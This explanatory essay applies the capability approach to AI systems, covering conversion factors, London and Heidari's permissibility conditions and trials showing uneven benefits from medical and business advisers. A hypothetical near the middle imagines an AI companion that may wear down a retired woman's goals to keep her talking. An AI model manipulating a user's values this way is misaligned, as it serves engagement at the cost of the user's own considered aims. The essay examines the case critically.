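# The capability approach applied to AI systems: conversion factors and the assessment of harm in context

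## The capability approach: resources, conversion factors and real options

The capability approach is a way of judging people's well-being, and the quality of the institutions around them, by what those people are really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built it into a theory of justice. It is an alternative to two more familiar measures, the goods people have and the satisfaction they report. Its best-known product is the Human Development Index, which Sen and the economist Mahbub ul Haq developed for the United Nations in 1990 and which combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen thought the index crude but accepted it because ul Haq convinced him that a single number could compete with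 GDP per head. Researchers now use the approach in public health, education and the design of technology. Applied to artificial intelligence, it focuses on what a person can do with an AI system, or when subject to one, given that person's skills, society and surroundings.

### Sen's question

People who favour equality have to decide what should be equal. Sen (1979) examined three answers in his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* Utilitarians want the largest sum of utility, meaning pleasure or satisfied desire, so they would move income towards whoever gains most from the next unit. Other philosophers look at each person's total utility and put the worst-off person first. John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods": rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect.

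Sen tested these answers on the case of a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as another man, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". Sen gives no figures, but suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, the wizard's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled man's is half the square root of his. A utilitarian would give the wizard 80 and the disabled man 20, because that division maximizes total utility, even though the disabled man already gets less from the same income. Putting the worst-off first reverses the shares, because the two men's utilities are equal when the disabled man has 80 and the wizard 20. A follower of Rawls would give them 50 each, since disability does not figure among primary goods.

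The utilitarian verdict holds only if the disabled man gains less from *extra* income, which Sen admits may not be the case. If a first wheelchair did more for him than the same money did for the wizard, a utilitarian would buy the wheelchair, but Sen objects that utilitarianism doesn't guarantee he will get one.

Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's treatment of goods as if they were advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person. Someone who cannot walk has to buy a wheelchair, and so needs more income for the same mobility as other people. Rawls had set such cases aside because he thought they distract moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answered that hard cases do exist, and that ordinary people also differ in health, climate, working conditions and even body size, which affects how much food and clothing they need.

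So far, putting the person with the least utility first works fairly well. Sen then supposed that the disabled man has a jolly disposition, hopes for little, or expects his reward in an afterlife, and so is as happy overall as anyone else. In the figures above, a fixed bonus of about 3.5 units of utility for cheerfulness makes the two men's utility equal when each has 50 units of income. Under this rule, the disabled man then has no claim to extra income, even though he still cannot get about. Anyone who thinks he should have help must justify it by something other than utility or primary goods. Sen proposed "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, to feed and clothe oneself, and to take part in the life of the community.

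Sen later gave a grimmer explanation of contentment. A 1985 passage, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the beggar, the landless labourer, the overworked servant and the subjugated housewife come to terms with their lot because they have to survive it. If asked, some of them may well say they are satisfied. A preference that a person forms by getting used to having few options is called an *adaptive preference*.

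Sen's case against the rival measures is stronger than his case for a replacement, and he said that his criticism would stand even if his own proposal failed. His approach still gives utility a place, since being happy is one of the things a person can be. Rawlsian liberals object that counting goods leaves everyone free to decide what a good life is, whereas measuring lives requires somebody to decide which activities count. Sen replies that two people with the same ideals and the same goods may still differ in how far they can live by those ideals, so an equal share of goods is less neutral than it looks. This is a good answer to the claim of neutrality, but it does not settle who decides which activities count, and Sen and Nussbaum disagreed on that question.

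### Functionings and capabilities

A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, holding a job or belonging to a community. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The usual example compares a person who is fasting for religious reasons with one who is starving because she cannot get food. Measuring only their nourishment might show no difference between them, but the person who is fasting could eat and so has a capability that the starving person lacks. Sen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), describes fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options".

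The word "real" matters in the definition because a person can be legally free to do something and still be unable to do it. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a citizen who has a full legal right to vote but cannot do so because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport.

A person's *capability set* consists of the combinations of functionings she could achieve, from which she chooses one. A poor single parent, for example, may be able to take a job with long hours or look after her children at home, but not both. Other people's choices also affect which combinations are open to her. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns (2017) describes a family that can afford higher education for only one child, so a teenager can study only if no older sibling has already done so.

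Sen usually speaks of doings and beings that people "have reason to value", which builds approval into the definitions of functioning and capability. Robeyns objects that suffering from severe stress is also a functioning, and that in a country that never punishes rape, some men have the capability to commit it. She would define both terms neutrally and argue separately about which capabilities a society should protect. Her convention is more useful for studying harm, because one person's new capability sometimes takes an option away from someone else.

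Capabilities are hard to observe. It is much easier to find out whether a woman voted than whether she could have voted, so researchers often measure functionings instead.

### The bicycle and the conversion factors

Sen liked to explain the capability approach with a bicycle, and *Design for Development* (Oosterlaken, 2009) quotes his 1983 version. The bicycle is a commodity, transportation is one of its characteristics, the ability to move about is a capability it gives its owner, and the pleasure of moving about is utility. Sen wants to measure the ability to move about, which comes between the bicycle and the pleasure. A person without legs might happen to find a bicycle delightful, but it would still not give them transport.

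A bicycle is a *resource*, the general word for a good, a service or a piece of information that a person can use. A *conversion factor* is a condition that affects how far a person can turn a resource into functionings. Robeyns sorts these conditions by where they come from:

- **Personal** conversion factors lie in the individual, for instance physical condition, reading skill, or having learned to ride as a child.
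- **Social** conversion factors come from the society around the person, and include public policy, discrimination, class and the customs that decide whether women may cycle.
- **Environmental** conversion factors come from the natural or built surroundings, such as the climate and the state of the roads.

A bicycle greatly extends what its owner can do in the Netherlands, which has good roads and many separate cycle lanes. Oosterlaken's 2013 dissertation, *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design*, points out that the same bicycle hardly extends what its owner can do in the Sahara.

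The division of conversion factors into personal, social and environmental is a convenience, and Sen's own list has five sources of variation. One is distribution within the family, which is easy to miss when a survey counts households. The Carnegie Council's *The Capabilities Advantage to Promoting Women's Human Rights* (2000) notes, for example, that money to build a shelter does little for a woman if her male relatives can take it from her by custom or even by law.

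Conversion factors also interact. A man who cannot walk is nearly immobile if he has no wheelchair, the roads are bad and the buses have steps. With a wheelchair, smooth roads and buses he can board, he can travel, although his impairment is unchanged. It would be odd to attribute one share of his former immobility to his legs and another to the buses. But spelling out the factors helps identify which conditions somebody could change, and Robeyns regards this as a main practical advantage of doing so.

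There is evidence that conversion matters on a large scale. Robeyns cites a 1997 study in which Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi used Chilean household survey data to test whether income could stand in for health, schooling and child nutrition. Income by itself was not a significant determinant of shortfalls in any of them, and its influence depended on other characteristics of the person, the household and the region. Comparisons between countries also support this. In the 2010 United Nations figures cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Philippines had an income per head of $4,002 and a life expectancy of 72.3 years, while South Africa had $9,812 and 52 years. These averages don't identify which conditions made the difference, but they show that people's health cannot be inferred from their income alone.

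### What capability theories share

Because Sen left so much open, people have used the name for very different projects. Robeyns therefore distinguishes the capability approach, a general framework, from the many capability theories that scholars build on it for particular purposes, such as measuring poverty or designing a school curriculum. She argues that all these theories must share a common core. Their central concepts are functionings and capabilities, and neither term implies that what it describes is good. Comparisons between people's situations use one or both concepts. Theorists must take conversion factors into account and distinguish means from ends, so that money, for example, counts only for what it enables people to do. They must also allow for several values, some of which, perhaps including fair procedure, may lie outside functionings and capabilities. Finally, they must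 treat each person as an end, so they cannot rely only on averages for a family or country, which can rise even when some members are no better off.

Outside this core a theorist has choices to make, including which capabilities matter and how to weigh them against each other.

### Where Sen and Nussbaum part

Nussbaum made those choices and wrote them down. Her ten *central capabilities*, which Oosterlaken prints in full, are:

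1. life of a normal length;
2. bodily health, including food and shelter;
3. bodily integrity, which covers free movement and safety from assault;
4. senses, imagination and thought, which depend on education and free expression;
5. emotions, including the ability to love and to grieve;
6. practical reason, the ability to form and examine a plan of life;
7. affiliation, which means living with others and having their respect as an equal;
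8. living with concern for other species;
9. play;
10. control over one's environment, both political, through participation, and material, through property and work.

Martha Nussbaum argues that every person is entitled to each of ten central capabilities up to a minimum level, the *threshold*, and that governments should guarantee it. She does not allow trade-offs, so excellent health care cannot make up for a ban on political speech. She leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the thresholds.

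Sen has always refused to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list" of capabilities. He thinks the people concerned should select and weigh them through public reasoning, and that the selection may change with the purpose. He also doubts that justice needs a fixed standard, since we can judge one arrangement less unjust than another without describing a perfect one. People can agree on how to rank some options without agreeing on exact weights. If four groups value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health, all four will still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health.

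Nussbaum and Sen are closer than the contrast between a fixed list and no list suggests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Nussbaum once treated her list as static but has since accepted that it could change. She also wants each country to work out the details for itself, and Sen selects particular capabilities in his empirical work. They still disagree about who should decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum's critics think she leaves too little room for democratic decision, while Sen's critics think that without a list nobody can say when a society has failed. Adaptive preferences make it harder to choose between a list and public discussion, because people who have learned to expect little bring their low expectations to the discussion. Nussbaum worries about relying on people's desires for this reason, and gives consultation only a supporting role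 in justifying her list. But a philosopher's list can be wrong about what matters to people the philosopher has never met.

### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum also distinguishes three levels of capability. A *basic capability* is the innate equipment a person needs to develop more advanced capabilities, such as a newborn's potential for speech. (Sen uses the same term for the freedom to do the few things that keep a person out of serious deprivation.) An *internal capability* is what a person develops from that equipment through growth, training and education, such as the ability to speak and argue a case. A *combined capability* is an internal capability together with outside circumstances that allow the person to use it. Nussbaum called it "the combination of internal formation with external possibility" in ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007).

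An eloquent government critic in a country that imprisons dissidents has the internal capability for political speech but lacks the combined capability. A change in the law could give her the combined capability without changing her skills.

Sen's capabilities are real opportunities, so they correspond to what Nussbaum calls combined capabilities, which include external conditions as well as a person's own abilities. Examining only the person, or only the device, therefore cannot establish what the person is able to do. Oosterlaken argues that technical artefacts help make up a capability, along with the individual and social structures, and that the continuing interaction of all three, in given physical circumstances, determines what someone can do.

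### From bicycles to AI systems

For years capability theorists used the bicycle as an example but took little interest in the technology itself. Oosterlaken thought this naive, and used a history of the bicycle by the sociologist Wiebe Bijker to explain why. The dominant model in the second half of the nineteenth century had a very large front wheel, because its riders were adventurous young men who wanted speed. The rider sat almost directly above the front axle, and a bump in the road could throw him off. Manufacturers worked towards the chain-driven "safety bicycle", which ordinary people could use for transport, only when they began to see women and older men as possible buyers. Details of design thus partly determined who gained mobility from bicycles, and Oosterlaken proposed a "capability sensitive design" that would consider this from the start.

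The engineer Annemarie Mink redesigned a silk-reeling machine for an Indian development organisation. The new version wasted less energy, made better yarn and was safer for the women who used it. It was also light enough to use at home, as the organisation had asked. Years later Mink looked into that requirement and found that it came mainly from men in the villages, who disliked women working in reeling centres, though the women liked the centres. Oosterlaken reports that the machine succeeded by the measures in the design brief but also made it easier to keep the women from each other's company, which falls under affiliation on Nussbaum's list.

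Nicholas Garnham's 1997 work on communications policy is one of the earliest applications of the capability approach to technology that Oosterlaken knows of. She sees a steep rise in such work from about 2006. Most of it dealt with mobile phones, internet centres and similar projects in poor countries, and several writers used the approach to criticise projects for putting too much weight on access. Newcomers can now learn to use the approach in design research from Kimhur and Janssen's (2025) guide in *Designing for Values*.

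In AI research, "capability" usually means what a model can do, such as solve a mathematical problem or write a working program. *Model performance* is a plainer term for this, and using it reserves "capability" for what people are able to do. Better model performance does not always expand people's capabilities. For example, a model may get better at answering medical questions, but a patient who cannot read its answers can do no more than before.

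A *model* is the trained network. A *system* is the model together with its interface, tools and safeguards. The *setting* consists of the users, the other people affected, and the organisation, infrastructure and rules that surround the system's use. A company can build the same model into a tutoring program and into software for a benefits office. Students may use the tutoring program in a classroom with a teacher present or on a shared phone with a weak signal. Personal, social and environmental conversion factors all belong to the setting.

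## How an AI system enlarges or reduces what a person can do

Two students can use the same tutoring program, one in a classroom and the other on a shared phone, and end up able to do different things. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a mathematical account of how this happens. London, a philosopher, and Heidari, a computer scientist, wanted both fields to work from the same definitions. They do not intend anyone to turn the mathematics into software that passes or fails products.

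Their formula adapts one of Sen's:

b = f(x; s, c)

The letter x stands for a person's resources, c for her characteristics, s for the relevant conditions of her society, and f for the way she uses what she has. The result, b, is a list of her functionings. Suppose an older woman reads books she chooses. Her bus fare and the books she can borrow are part of x. Her eyesight and her knowledge of English are part of c. The road to the library and the absence of any custom that would keep her at home are part of s. Her f is to take the bus, borrow a book and read it. If she loses her sight or the library closes, b no longer includes reading.

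c holds the personal conversion factors, and s holds the social ones and much of the environment. London and Heidari added s to Sen's notation. When the woman makes a choice, she can vary x and f but not c or s. Over the years she may also change c and s, for instance by learning another language or moving house.

### Options, thresholds and life plans

Each combination of resources and ways of using them that is open to the woman produces some b. The set of all these results is Q, her capability set, which describes the options she has before she chooses among them. London and Heidari identify two parts of this set.

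Q* contains the results in Q that bring the person up to the threshold on every capability in Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. The thresholds are the same in every society and for rich and poor. They vary only with c, because a person with a profound disability may be unable to reach a level that others can. Everyone is entitled to a non-empty Q*.

M contains the best lives available to her by her own standards, meaning the lives in Q that no other available life beats. One life beats another only if it is at least as good for each of her goals and better for at least one. Unlike Sen's version, the framework does not force her goals onto a single scale. Only her considered, well-informed goals count here, and passing preferences go into a separate ranking.

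Suppose the woman has retired and has two goals, to study and to spend time with her grandchildren. She scores four possible lives from 0 to 4 on each goal. The scores are invented.

| Possible life | Study | Grandchildren | In Q*? | In M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stay in her village | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| B. Move to a town with a large library | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| C. Move to a town with a small library, just as far away | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
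| D. Enrol at a distant university and give up her medicine to pay the fees | 4 | 0 | No | Yes |

Life C is not in M because B is better for study and no worse for the grandchildren. Life D puts her health below the threshold, so it is not in Q*, but she may still want it because no other life is as good for study. A woman who picks D when she could have had A is in a different position from one whose only option is D, much as a person who fasts differs from one who starves.

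### Where the AI system comes in

London and Heidari use "interaction" to mean any change that another person or an AI system makes to someone's available resources, characteristics or social conditions. Arguably, the definition should also include changes to how a person can use what she already has (f), since an AI system may give people new ways to do so.

In the simplest case, an AI system is a resource. An assistant that plans meals within a budget adds to its owner's resources, x, and she decides whether to use it. Information is also a resource, including information about how to use the assistant.

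Other people have no such choice. A job-seeker may never learn that screening software has rejected her application, although it has changed her prospects. She does not use the software herself, and for her it is part of s, the conditions under which she looks for work. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes AI systems more broadly as shaping and constraining the environment in which people act and make choices. One example it gives is the recommender system, which filters what people see online. Filtering cuts users off from other points of view only when they get little news or education from anywhere else, so the same recommender may narrow one person's idea of what to aim for in life and leave another's unchanged.

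Ratti classes London and Heidari's work as "ethics in AI", his name for attempts to build moral commitments into a system's design. He reserves "ethics of AI" for the study of systems together with their context. The first label fits London and Heidari's hope of guiding designers, but it doesn't capture their formula's attention to context. The formula's terms describe a person and her circumstances, not a training set or a trained network, and the AI system appears only through its effect on that person and her circumstances.

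A system can also change the person, and therefore c. Someone who practises a language with a chatbot every day may gain a skill that she keeps after her subscription ends, while someone who lets software do all her writing may lose her skill at it. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, separates AI's effects on people's internal abilities from its effects on the options open to them. This is useful because the two can move in opposite directions. A translation app, for example, can let an immigrant deal with the authorities at once but remove her reason to learn the language. London and Heidari's framework is less suited to such cases because it describes a person at the time of the interaction and leaves out how her actions and abilities affect each other over a lifetime.

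The addition, f, covers cases such as a shop owner who already has a computer and a standard business program. A generative model may let her alter the program by describing what she wants in plain language, so that she can do more with the resources she already had. One could treat the instructions as information, and so as part of x, but listing f separately draws attention to resources that people own but cannot yet exploit.

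### A health adviser for four people

Suppose that a health service gives an AI adviser to four people, so that x = 1 for each of them. The adviser writes its answers and is always right. Two of the four can read them (c = 1) and two cannot (c = 0). In each pair, one person has a clinic within reach (s = 1) and the other does not (s = 0). Assume as well that nobody has another way to find out what is wrong, and that nobody goes to a clinic without knowing. Then

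knows what is wrong = x × c

gets treated = knows what is wrong × s

| Person | c | s | Knows what is wrong | Gets treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, has a clinic | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Reads, has no clinic | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Cannot read, has a clinic | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Cannot read, has no clinic | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

These results are the most that each person can achieve. The first person could also ignore the adviser, or find out what is wrong and stay at home, so her capability set has three entries: neither knowledge nor treatment, knowledge alone, and both. The second person's set has two entries, and each of the others' sets has one.

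The adviser would get a perfect score on an accuracy test in all four cases. *CARE* (2026), a framework for judging reproductive health tools, adds "sociotechnical" conversion factors to the usual three kinds to cover the effects of a tool's design. For example, an adviser that gives its answers only in writing makes illiteracy an obstacle to medical knowledge.

Now take the fourth person, who can neither read nor reach a clinic, and give the adviser a voice. She still cannot read, so c stays at 0, but c no longer matters to whether she understands the answer. The first formula becomes

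knows what is wrong = x × (the larger of c and voice)

where voice is 1 if the adviser speaks and 0 if it does not.

| What the fourth person gets | Knows what is wrong | Gets treated |
|---|---|---|
| Voice interface alone | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Clinic alone | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Voice interface and clinic | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The voice interface brings her knowledge without treatment. The clinic alone brings neither, because she doesn't know that she should go there.

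An improvement in the average can leave out people who can neither read nor get to a clinic. If the four combinations of literacy and clinic access are equally common, the original adviser lets a quarter of the population get treated, those who can read and have a clinic. A voice interface for everyone raises this to a half, because it helps people who have a clinic but can't read. Clinics for everyone, without the voice interface, also raise it to a half, by helping people who can read but had no clinic. An evaluator would report either project as a success, but neither would get treatment to anyone who had lacked both.

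Multiplying ones and zeros simplifies real cases. A neighbour may read the answer aloud, so that a social factor makes up for a personal one, and people do go to clinics without a diagnosis. The adviser could also adapt. If it noticed the missing clinic, it might suggest a remedy available at home, and the second formula would no longer hold. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI advice, fixes the person's conversion factors in each scenario and measures whether a model recognises them and offers something she can feasibly do.

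### Permission and benefit

London and Heidari set two conditions that an interaction must meet to be morally permissible. Condition 1 requires that if a person had at least one life above all the thresholds (Q*) before the interaction, she still has one afterwards. Condition 2 requires that for each of her best available lives (M), the new Q contains one that is at least as good for every one of her goals. Meeting both conditions does not prove that an interaction is permissible.

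If tenant-screening software turns down the retired woman in the earlier example for every flat in the two towns, she loses lives B and C. Condition 1 holds, because she can stay in her village, but Condition 2 fails, because none of her remaining options matches B. If the software kept her out of only the second town, she would lose only C, which is worse than B, and both conditions would hold. A system may take away one of her best lives if it supplies a replacement that is as good for both study and time with the grandchildren. It may not take away a little time with the grandchildren in return for much more study, because only she may decide on that exchange.

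Benefits also come in degrees. A smart speaker that lets her play music without picking up her phone gives her a *weak benefit*, an improvement by her everyday preferences, but doesn't change the table. A *meaningful benefit* improves either her access to the central capabilities or M. An AI tutor good enough to give her a score of 3 for study in her own village, while keeping her 3 for the grandchildren, would improve M, because this new life is better than both A and B and leaves D open. Almost any product gives somebody a weak benefit, and London and Heidari warn that sellers can let buyers expect more. Meaningful benefits are rarer, and London said in a Carnegie Mellon University article that "it is difficult to do things that are really beneficial."

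The person in the health example who could read but had no clinic now knows what is wrong with her. How much this benefits her depends on her plans. The knowledge is useful if she wants time to settle her affairs or will move to the city for treatment, but it may not help her at all if she wanted only to be cured.

Two of the formal definitions need repair. Weak benefit requires that each old option has a new one at least as good, and that some new option is better than some old one. An interaction that changed nothing would meet this definition if the person already had two options and preferred one, because the preferred option would also be among the new options and would be better than the other old one. The formula for improving Q* has a more serious fault. It compares a new life in Q* with an old one, but a person below the thresholds has no old life in Q*. The formula therefore leaves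 out people whom a system lifts above a threshold for the first time, although London and Heidari call this the most significant kind of benefit. Adding a clause that counts any change from an empty Q* to a non-empty one as assistance would fix this.

### One monitor, five wrongs

The framework also describes ways one person can misuse power over another through AI. London and Heidari return several times to an older woman whose family installs a surveillance device in her home, and variations on her case can illustrate all five wrongs they discuss. Suppose her son installed it because he is afraid she will fall.

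This is *paternalism*, since the son is limiting his mother's options for her own good. Paternalism is sometimes justified. Suppose a man deep in conversation on a subway platform steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off it. The friend knows where he wants to go, the man is unaware of a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is minor compared with taking the wrong train. London and Heidari require all four conditions. The son does not meet them if his mother would rather have privacy than safety, or if he could have asked her. A person can also choose such interference for herself, for example by installing software that disconnects scam calls. London and Heidari accept this, but they do not want designers to make AI systems paternalistic in general, because a system will often be wrong about what its user values.

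If the son says he will stop helping his mother unless she keeps the device, he is *coercing* her. He threatens to replace her Q with one she regards as worse, and he has no right to do so. Once job openings have moved onto its website, a company can do something similar by demanding private information from anyone who wants to see them.

He might instead tell her that the device only detects falls, when it also records her visitors. *Deception* distorts her information by hiding an option, misstating her abilities or making a choice look better than it is. Her other options may all remain, so deception is a loss under the framework only because information counts as a resource. Chatbots pose another risk of this kind, because a user who believes that a chatbot has feelings may confide in it or follow its advice against her own interests.

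*Exploitation* has a different motive, the material advantage of someone other than the person herself. The manufacturer might offer her the monitor at a discount in return for the right to sell her recordings, and she might understand the terms and accept. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, and the offer added an option to Q. If the terms are unfair, London and Heidari still condemn them under Condition 1. They argue that Nussbaum's affiliation includes being respected as an equal, and that someone who gets an unfair deal falls below that threshold. The verdict may well be right, but it depends mostly on a judgement about fairness and little on the comparison of option sets.

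The widest category is *domination*, in which one party can get another to act as it wishes, whatever the other's values are. London and Heidari give the example of somebody who controls what a social media platform shows its users and spreads misinformation during a political campaign. This person may want influence rather than money. The two conditions cover domination when he uses his power. If he holds it in reserve, they do not apply, because no interaction has taken place and nobody's x, c or s has changed.

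### Losses that pass the test

Condition 1 is easy to satisfy. The retired woman could lose lives A and B, the two she would choose between if she wanted to stay healthy, and Condition 1 would still hold because C is above the thresholds. London and Heidari intend this, because they regard Condition 1 as a social minimum and use Condition 2 to protect what people care about.

But Condition 2 protects only what people already care about. Suppose the woman grew up being told that study was not for people like her, and now gives it no weight. The grandchildren are then her only goal, A is her only best life, and a system that closed off B, C and D would meet both conditions. The problem of adaptive preferences therefore arises here too. Requiring her goals to be considered and well informed gives some protection, but only if somebody can tell a considered goal from an adaptive one.

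Condition 1 also does not apply to people who start below a threshold. If bodily health requires treatment, then all four people in the health example had an empty Q* before the AI adviser arrived, so no interaction with it could empty the set. London and Heidari say in a footnote that the minimal duty in such cases is not to impede the person's access to basic capabilities any further. That rule belongs in the condition itself, since Nussbaum designed the thresholds for these people.

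Letting thresholds depend on c creates a further difficulty, because an interaction can change c. A system that caused a profound disability could therefore lower the standard it must meet under Condition 1, and the victim might count as being above her new threshold. London and Heidari introduced the dependence for people who already have such disabilities, so the sensible reading is to use the threshold she had before the interaction.

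They also acknowledge a limit: they treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. The framework can represent an app that tempts someone to act on a passing desire against her considered goals, but not one that changes those goals. Suppose the retired woman talks to an AI companion every evening, and after a year no longer cares about study. The companion has not closed a library or used up her money, so every life in the table is still open to her. Both conditions hold under both her old values and her new ones. She may have changed her mind for good reasons, or the companion may have worn her down to keep her talking. An assessor would have to look at how the change came about, and Q does not contain that information.

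### Two applicants and one job

People's options also depend on one another. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, criticizes writers on capabilities for neglecting this, and illustrates it with the sale of a car. Sona paid $500 for the car and offers it for $600 to Ravi, who values it at $900. If they trade, he gains $300 and she gains $100. Then Ravi gets a gun and threatens her to get the car for nothing. He can now gain $900 while she loses $500. The growth in his capability set has made hers worse.

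Condition 2 gives the right result in the gun case, because Sona has lost an option and got nothing in exchange. It works less well for honest competition. Suppose two people apply for one job, and the best life available to each includes having it. If the job counts as part of both applicants' Q, hiring either one removes it from the other's, and Condition 2 forbids the appointment unless the loser has an equally good alternative. It also forbids cancelling the vacancy, which would take the job from both. The employer then has no permissible course of action, however fair the selection. The same problem arises when an applicant beats a rival because an AI tutor has prepared her well for the interview.

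Parikh considers an *independence condition*, under which a person's use of a capability changes only her own situation, and remarks that this condition does not hold in the real world. It certainly does not hold in a labour market.

A better answer is that neither applicant ever had the job among her options, only a fair chance of getting it. Condition 2 would then apply to the rules of the competition, before anyone knows the result. A fair contest would meet the condition, but screening software that marks an applicant down for her accent would not, because it takes away a chance she was entitled to. This fits most people's sense of what the loser can complain about. But it requires entries in b for chances as well as for achieved functionings, and an independent account of which chances are fair. London and Heidari say that their framework does not settle whose claims should come first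 when several people stand to benefit from an AI system. So Condition 2 cannot be applied to scarce goods until someone answers a question about justice that the framework leaves open.

### Sugden's objection

All of this assumes that someone can write out Q and assess its size or quality. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, explain why counting the options fails to do this. A person with ten ways of walking to work has more options than a person who can either walk or cycle, but she arguably has less freedom of choice. Being able to get to work on one leg also doesn't help someone who can already walk there. They propose dropping every option that another beats on all dimensions of well-being, then scoring the rest with a method that can be adjusted between counting only the best option and also giving weight to having several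 good ones.

The economist Robert Sugden sees a more basic problem. The full title of his 2003 paper, *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, refers to "the impossibility of measuring" opportunity. In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* (2010), he argues that measures based on the contents of an option set miss the open-ended side of opportunity, which he thinks liberals should value. A list can include only what its author has thought of, and part of the value of living in a free society is that people come up with things to do that nobody had listed.

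London and Heidari cite the 2003 paper and accept its main lesson. They define Q but choose not to measure freedom by it directly. Instead, they ask whether Q* is empty and whether M has improved or worsened. This avoids counting and is enough for most purposes. A person doesn't need a complete list of her possible lives to know that a benefits system has left her without food or closed off the career she wanted.

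It does not answer the point about open-endedness, because Q* and M are both parts of Q, and any option missing from Q is also missing from them. This matters more for some AI systems than for others. An assessor can list most of what résumé-screening software does to an applicant. Making such a list is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users keep finding new uses for it, and some of the most valuable or harmful uses may not have occurred to anyone when the assessor drew up the list.

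Sugden prefers to think of opportunity as mutual advantage, which needs no list of options, and he would discuss fairness in terms of real income. Using income this way is open to the objection Sen made with his wheelchair example. When an AI system's effects depend on reading skill or distance from a clinic, even a flawed list of options is more informative than an income figure.

Sugden also charges that the capability approach lets theorists or society judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly. Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, replies that this charge succeeds only against a narrow reading of Sen. It has less force against Nussbaum, who would let people act on whatever desires they have if they do no harm to others. London and Heidari's framework mostly avoids the problem, since it lets the retired woman choose life D and give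 up her medicine. But they also say that society can reasonably prohibit some very dangerous pastimes, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, and that a prohibition for the climbers' own good must meet their tests for justified paternalism. A ban fails those tests when applied to a climber who knows the risks and has thought about them, because she is not acting from ignorance. If climbing is part of her best available life and nothing else matches it, Condition 2 forbids the ban.

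## Why the same AI system helps some users more than others

In the example of the four people, the health adviser was always right, and each person either could or could not read its answers. Real users differ by degrees in personal conversion factors such as how well they describe a problem, how fluent they are in the system's language and how well they judge advice. To find out how much these factors matter, researchers have given the same system to many people and compared the results.

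Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to work through medical scenarios either with one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or without AI. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a paper on the dangers of letting such models make clinical decisions alone, reports that the models identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given well-prepared descriptions of the scenarios. It also reports that participants using the same models identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

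By these figures, gaps in the models' knowledge account for roughly 5 percentage points of the shortfall, and the conversation between person and model accounts for another 60. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the orderly case that a test presents to a model. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. A patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave some out, and a chatbot that answers without asking questions first will miss them. The patient may also settle on the wrong condition even when the chatbot mentions the right one.

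Users with medical training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model recognised the disease, and none of those without it did. Because the cases differed from Bean's, comparing the two trials doesn't isolate the effect of training. But they show that access to a model can greatly help one group of users without measurably helping another.

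### A business adviser in Kenya

Advice can also do harm. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and computer shops. A random half of the owners got unlimited use of an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. The researchers then tracked a combined index of revenue and profit.

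On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But owners whose businesses were below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners with the guide. Those above the median did about 15% better, although the interval for their gain just includes zero. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger, with an estimate of 0.27 standard deviations and an interval from 0.06 to 0.48.

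The researchers first attributed the split to the weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they concluded that the two groups had acted on different parts of the advice, and that neither the questions nor the advice itself explained the split. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they report that everyone received some generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, along with ideas that suited the particular business. The weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic suggestions, which often raised their costs or cut their margins without bringing in enough business. Among the stronger owners, a cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold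 sodas to waiting customers.

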